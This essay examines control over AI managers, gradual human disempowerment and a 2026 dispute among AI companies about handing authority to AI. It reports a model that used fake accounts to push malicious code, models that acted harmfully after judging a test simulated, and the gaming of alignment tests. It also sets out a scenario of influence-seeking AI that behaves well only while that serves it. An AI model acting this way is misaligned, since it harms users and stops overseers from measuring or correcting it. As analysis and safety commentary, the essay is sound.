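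Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that is careless because it thinks nothing is real could behave better in a real shop. If all the misbehaviour in the invented example came from scenarios in which the model suspected a test, the rate in the others was zero. So the test result alone is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0% to 60% in those other scenarios. The upper end is very unlikely, because suspecting a test is not the same as being sure of one, but the score doesn't rule it out.

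XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. Either could also explain the fall from about 80% to about 30% in Anthropic's replication. Better training probably explains some of it, since adding alignment exercises also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, but nobody has published a way to tell how much.

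### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. It claims that Anthropic's models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment the company knows about should do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of failure. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

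The rating had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also points out that the company disclosed it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from enough to confidently rule out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the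 public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. It allowed such criticism to be published, which is some evidence that the review was independent.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), had much better access. It examined the risk that AI will speed up AI research dangerously, and again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold meant to serve as an early warning. A trigger for demoting an AI manager has the same weakness if the people who want to keep using the system also decide whether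 the trigger has been met.

METR agreed that the risk was low because of limited capability, which should worry anyone planning years ahead. Limited capability protects people only until the next model, whereas good alignment would keep protecting them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger thought most current models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. Cotra adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether models might undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment tests. She wants companies to publish the evidence behind their judgements, because outsiders can't turn private opinions into standards.

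### What reliable control would mean for an AI manager

Avoiding catastrophe is the wrong standard for judging control over AI systems that set rotas and dismiss staff, because a system far too weak to threaten humanity could still dismiss the wrong people for years. Complete control, which Wiener said designers had lost, is too strict a standard, since no employer has it over human managers either.

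A workable standard has to cover the system's behaviour when nobody is testing it. The designer should be able to state how often the system will depart from its instructions in decisions like the deployer's, and that figure should be accurate in real use. If it isn't, the designer has to find and fix the fault while it is still practical for the deployer to stop. The fix also has to work outside the tests that revealed the problem.

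Designers don't yet meet the first requirement. Anthropic's pre-release tests failed to predict what Mythos 5 would do in an unfamiliar situation, and test scores are hard to interpret when a model may have recognised the test. Designers partly meet the second requirement. Anthropic acted within weeks of finding the incidents, but one incident had gone unnoticed for seven months and the filter gap for eleven. Either delay would use up much of the eighteen-month correction window in the earlier example before the chain learned of the problem. The lower rates in newer models are encouraging for the third requirement, but it is unclear how far they extend beyond the tests.

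The deployer can make up for some of this by checking the system's ordinary decisions, which are not tests. The chain in the staged handover needed 15 days to check 3,000 rota decisions. But if it dismisses 2,000 people a year and reviews every case, it needs 18 months to check 3,000 dismissals. If the system were wrong in 3% of those cases, 90 people would have lost their jobs unfairly by then.

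A retail chain can reasonably let a current system set shelf prices or draft staff rotas, even though its designer doesn't fully understand it. But to let the system dismiss staff, the chain would need the designer's assurance from the first day, and no designer can yet give one that the evidence supports.

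## Whether a gradual handover across society can be reversed

A company that takes decisions back from an AI manager depends on people and organisations that never handed theirs over. Klarna could add customer service staff because its suppliers still had trained people. The people Robodebt harmed could turn to journalists, tribunals and eventually a court. If nearly every organisation delegates over the same years, much of this outside help may disappear. Organisations might then be unable to make a correction together that one company could easily make on its own.

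Jan Kulveit and five other researchers argued in 2025 that a whole society could permanently lose control through a gradual handover to AI, which they call gradual disempowerment. Their five-step argument doesn't require any AI system to seek power or disobey its owner.

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also vote and choose what to buy, but the ability to strike, resign or refuse to cooperate gives them extra influence.
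2. AI reduces that need as it becomes a cheaper or better way to do the work, including management and administration.
3. Institutions that don't need people have less reason to serve them.
4. Changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend more on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.
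5. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process, even if most of them want to.

The third step is easiest to see in a government's budget. Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages, and half of all workers go on strike. It loses 35% of its revenue until they return, so ministers have to negotiate. If AI profits supply most of the revenue and wages only 10%, the same strike costs the government 5% of its revenue. The strikers still have their votes and legal rights, but much less bargaining power.

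Some political scientists have found a similar effect in countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Others dispute how strong the effect is. Norway has a great deal of oil and has stayed a healthy democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found the oil.

Retired people are a possible counterexample to the argument. They do no paid work, yet many democracies protect their pensions because they vote. If voting is enough to protect pensioners, it might be enough to protect everyone. But workers may also defend pensions because they expect to retire themselves. No country has tested whether a whole population could keep its influence after losing its economic importance, so the third step of the argument is plausible but unproven.

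### Why obedient systems would not be enough

Much AI safety research is about making each system do what its designer or owner wants. Success would prevent many of the faults found in tests of current models, but it wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, because owners can want to do things that harm everyone if all owners do them.

Suppose 100 companies each have an AI manager that follows instructions perfectly. A company gains $10 million by replacing its staff, but this also shrinks the tax base and customers' incomes, at a cost of $15 million spread equally over all 100 companies. A company that does this alone bears only $150,000 of that cost, so it gains $9.85 million overall. If all of them do it, each gains $10 million but loses $15 million, so every owner ends up $5 million worse off even though every AI manager did exactly what its owner asked.

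A law could solve this problem, just as laws limit pollution, if legislators still respond to voters. But the companies that gain the most from automation can also spend the most on opposing such a law.

Obedient AI could also advise ordinary citizens well, helping them find out what was happening, organise, and draft the law themselves. That is a fair reason to doubt that people would let themselves lose control, but understanding a problem doesn't give them the power to solve it. All 100 owners in the example could follow the arithmetic, and each would still do better by automating. Good advice is most useful while people still have bargaining power.

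### Christiano and Kasirzadeh

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar drift in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In its first half, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, while goals that are hard to measure fall behind. For example, a police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. A benefit office that used AI to improve its figures could look better every year while claimants' lives got worse. Its managers would see complaints falling and have little reason to step in.

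The second half of Christiano's essay describes a different risk, that training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well for as long as that helps them get it. During a war or natural disaster, some of these systems might fail and set off failures in others, and people might not be able to recover control. Gradual disempowerment requires only something like what the first half describes. Showing that AI systems have no goals of their own would therefore answer the second half of the essay but not Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

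The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh is more concerned with damage than with lost influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her 2025 account, which contrasts sudden catastrophes with the slow build-up of less severe harms, including manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. In her account, each harm weakens the institutions people would use to deal with the others, until society collapses and can't recover.

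Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly a society repairs them. A country that suffers eight serious harms a year and can repair ten has none left over. If the harms reduce its capacity to seven, perhaps because people stop trusting the courts and the press, one harm a year goes unrepaired. The growing backlog may then reduce its capacity further.

In Kasirzadeh's account, people would see their society getting worse, so somebody may raise the alarm. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a society could look prosperous until its people tried to change something and found that they couldn't.

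### The case that institutions will adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there will be time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that ordinary organisations adopt AI much more slowly than AI research advances. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give courts, regulators and companies time to learn. They also expect more jobs to consist of supervising AI. If so, institutions would still need people, and the second step of the disempowerment argument would fail.

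*AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise relations among people. Farrell and Shalizi don't expect even very advanced AI to produce a bureaucracy without people in it, and they think the consequences will be messier than either utopian or catastrophic forecasts.

Surveys of management software fit this view fairly well, since most tools still advise managers or propose actions for them to approve. Software development fits it badly, as the Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September. An AI company is an extreme case, but the figure suggests adoption can be quick where the work is easy to check.

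Slow adoption also helps only if people use the time to correct problems. The Australian government had five years between the first legal warning about Robodebt and the end of income averaging. A slow handover could be harder to reverse than a fast one, because experienced staff would have retired by the time they were needed again.

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that if AI improves gradually and many organisations adopt it, failures will mostly be small, and people can study and fix them as they do with other technologies. In a 2019 reply to Christiano, he pointed out that economists have studied for decades how people manage agents who know more than they do. This research doesn't show that losses become catastrophic as the agents get cleverer. Aghion and Tirole's model partly supports him, because in it a poorly informed manager can do well as long as the agent's interests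 stay close to hers.

But the manager in that model never loses her formal authority. Economists usually assume that an employer can dismiss an agent and that a court will enforce a contract. Kulveit and colleagues worry that those powers will weaken too, so research that takes them for granted can't show whether they will last.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published a detailed critique of the gradual scenarios in August 2026. His main objection is that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts describe harmful economic, cultural and political changes that reinforce one another, with hardly any reactions that slow them down. In his view, both accounts treat people as onlookers to these changes.

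Jedlička expects people to fight back, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. Farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups were. He also expects countries to move at different speeds, because European labour protections and Chinese state control differ so much from the American approach. Fear of advanced AI could change its development before it arrives, a possibility he calls a social singularity.

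Invented figures can show where he and Kulveit disagree. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each loss causes another that is 60% as large, first in politics, then in culture, then in the economy again. The losses are 10, 6, 3.6 and so on, for a total of 25 points. If protests and new laws undo half of each further loss, each is only 30% as large as the one before, and the total is about 14. If each loss instead causes another that is 120% as large, the losses keep growing until people have no influence left. Protests and laws that undid half of each further loss would cut the 120% to 60% and hold the total at 25.

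So resistance could determine whether the loss is limited or complete, and leaving it out is a serious gap. It is less clear whether resistance would stay strong. If a government uses AI to police its streets, it has no human officers there who could mutiny, and clerks achieve little by striking once they are no longer needed. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolt but assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. He thinks they explore this too briefly.

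His historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He accepts that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against assuming that societies will escape because they have escaped before. One of the mechanisms he wants to add, lock-in from early choices, would make a handover harder to reverse.

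The point about different countries may be his best. If some countries kept people in charge of administration, they could show the others that human administration still works and lend them trained staff, much as outside suppliers did for Klarna. This would help less if the same few companies supplied AI to all the countries.

### Dependence, lost influence and permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the failure-mode analysis from October 2026, distinguishes between relying heavily on AI, losing meaningful influence, and losing that influence permanently. The table applies these distinctions to a benefit office.

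| Condition | What people can still do | In the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Change the system's goals or replace it, at a cost | Staff can't pay claims without the AI system, but when parliament changes the rules, the payments change |
| Loss of influence | Object, with little effect | Parliament changes the rules, but payments hardly change and ministers can't find out why |
| Permanent loss | Nothing that would realistically restore their influence | No trained officials, usable records or other suppliers remain, and nobody has the power to rebuild them |

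The analysis uses two quantities to distinguish the last two. One is how much influence people have now, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. The other is the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently. A country whose government suspends elections for a year scores low on the first but may still have a good chance of recovering. A country can also score high on the first and low on the second, for example, if its citizens win most of their appeals today while the last officials who could run the system without AI are retiring.

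Claims that a loss of control is permanent need a lot of evidence. If a country hasn't regained control after ten years, this shows only that recovery is slow. Showing that the loss is permanent would also require explaining why every realistic way of regaining control will remain unavailable. The gradual scenarios describe in some detail how people could lose influence, but are less convincing on why they could never regain it.

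Gradual loss still belongs in any estimate of AI risk because it can happen without a disaster. Suppose somebody puts the chance of a permanent loss that involves a catastrophe at 2%, and the chance of one without a catastrophe at 3%. The total risk is 5%, but an estimate that counts only catastrophes would be 2%.

The analysis also doesn't specify whose influence counts. If a few hundred owners of AI companies controlled everything, humanity as a whole would have plenty of influence even though most people had none. It makes little difference to someone waiting for a benefit payment whether nobody can overrule the system or only a stranger on another continent can.

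### Whether small harms warn of large ones

Hanson's argument works well if the large harms are bigger versions of the small ones, as is often the case with wrong debts and unfair rejections. If harms costing $1 million are 100 times as common as harms costing $100 million, a society will on average see 100 small harms before the first large one. That is plenty of warning, and fixing the shared cause prevents both.

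Lost bargaining power, by contrast, is hard to recognise as a harm. When a chain replaces 400 managers with AI, customers may notice only lower prices and fewer empty tills. The chain has also lost 400 people who could have refused to carry out a bad order, but nobody reports that loss as an incident. The chance *c* of recognising this harm in the sampling formula is therefore close to zero, however many decisions people check.

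Researchers could test how well small harms predict this loss of influence. They could record how often appeals, strikes, court orders and new laws change what an institution does, both before and after public bodies and industries delegate decisions. They could compare these figures with the number of complaints and reported incidents. If influence fell while incidents stayed flat, small harms would be a poor warning. If incidents rose before influence fell, Hanson's optimism would have good support.

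The other testable question is whether the people who could once correct a harm still have the power to do so. Delays in correcting harms measure this fairly directly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, decision delay and removal time should stay the same or shrink as institutions gain experience with AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, both should lengthen, even if better monitoring finds harms sooner.

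Past cases can't show which is happening. England withdrew its algorithm-generated exam grades far faster than Australia ended Robodebt's income averaging, but both systems predate current AI and differed from each other in many other ways. The US Defense Department's removal of Claude shows that in 2026 a government could still stop using a major AI system within months, though the department mostly switched to other AI systems.

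Benefit agencies could produce better data by regularly deciding some claims without AI, as the supermarket chain could do with its rotas, and publishing how long they needed to prepare. If that time kept rising, it would be a mistake to wait for proof of a permanent loss, because the proof would come too late.

### The dispute among AI companies

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve event that society might come to rely on AI systems it can't really understand, and go off in a strange direction without anyone acting maliciously (The Washington Times, 2025). This is close to gradual disempowerment, though he didn't use the term.

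In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard on what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that, in his view, people share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. He published a version of the lecture the next month as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a similar attitude in an unnamed employee of a large AI company, who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed.

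On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, for the news site Axios, that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed sources told her that some employees agreed that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should. The reasoning is that once AI is clearly better than people at tasks such as preventing disasters, more people would die if humans stayed in charge.

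Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. But Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions than AI would. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

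Rivals had criticised the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He wrote that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. According to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* (2026), he called government by AI a "terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times notes that Amodei's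 post did not address his earlier remarks.

Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that he supports a handover from his writing and from clearer statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record and thinks Axios framed the story uncharitably, since people obviously let AI make some decisions already. He argues that AI companies all reject a handover but that none has a stable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI.

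Mills's report is reasonable evidence that some Anthropic employees hold this view, but weak evidence of how many do, because her sources are unnamed and rivals gain from making Anthropic look extreme. In public, the companies' leaders mostly agree. Amodei accused his critics of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products, and all three companies do sell systems that take over more and more work.

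### Does Amodei's line hold for management?

Amodei opposes letting AI govern society, but he distinguishes this from letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). He thinks more automation of such tasks is often desirable and would save lives, but that slowing or stopping some of it may make sense to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to build more powerful AI.

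The line between performing a task and governing works well for a car but less well for administration. A car's passenger chooses the destination and can see whether the car is going there, and the ride doesn't change anyone else's rights. In administration, completing a task many times can amount to governing. Robodebt's task was to match tax records with benefit claims, but by averaging incomes, it subjected hundreds of thousands of people to a rule that parliament had never passed.

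A language model could do this in a less obvious way. Suppose the law stops payments to anyone who misses an appointment "without good reason", and an AI system decides 500,000 claims a year. If 4% of those claims depend on what counts as a good reason, the system decides that for 20,000 people a year. Human officials also interpret vague laws, but they disagree with one another, and their disagreements help bring the question to a court or a minister. If a single system applies the same interpretation to every claim, nobody may ever raise the question.

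Companies differ from governments because a worker who dislikes one chain's rotas can look for a job at another. This protection weakens when many employers use the same software. If most shops in a town reject anyone with a two-year gap in their CV, the rule affects a parent returning to work much as a law would, but she can't vote to change it.

Amodei's line also protects formal authority better than real authority. A parliament could vote on every bill while AI systems drafted the bills, forecast their effects and summarised the public's comments. These are all tasks, so no AI would be governing in Amodei's sense. Yet the members might have no more influence than the store manager who chooses among three rotas that all put the same people on Sunday night. Amodei seems partly aware of this. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese account of his post, reports that he thinks people may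 want to keep doing some things that AI does better, so that they still understand and control what matters to them.

Lovely (2026) goes further in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that trying to replace people with machines is incompatible with a truly democratic approach to AI because nobody voted for it. This seems too strong, since voters rarely approve technologies in advance and legislatures can still restrict this one. But the claim fits the first step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because people who lose their jobs to AI also lose some of the influence they would need to restrict it.

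For management and administration, a more useful test would be whether the people affected can get a decision changed and whether the organisation could do the work for a month without the system. A benefit office with a good appeals process and enough trained staff would pass even if AI decided most claims, but it would fail if nobody left there could decide a claim, even if the system's task were narrow. An office that passes in 2027 could fail in 2032 with the same system because its last experienced officials have retired.
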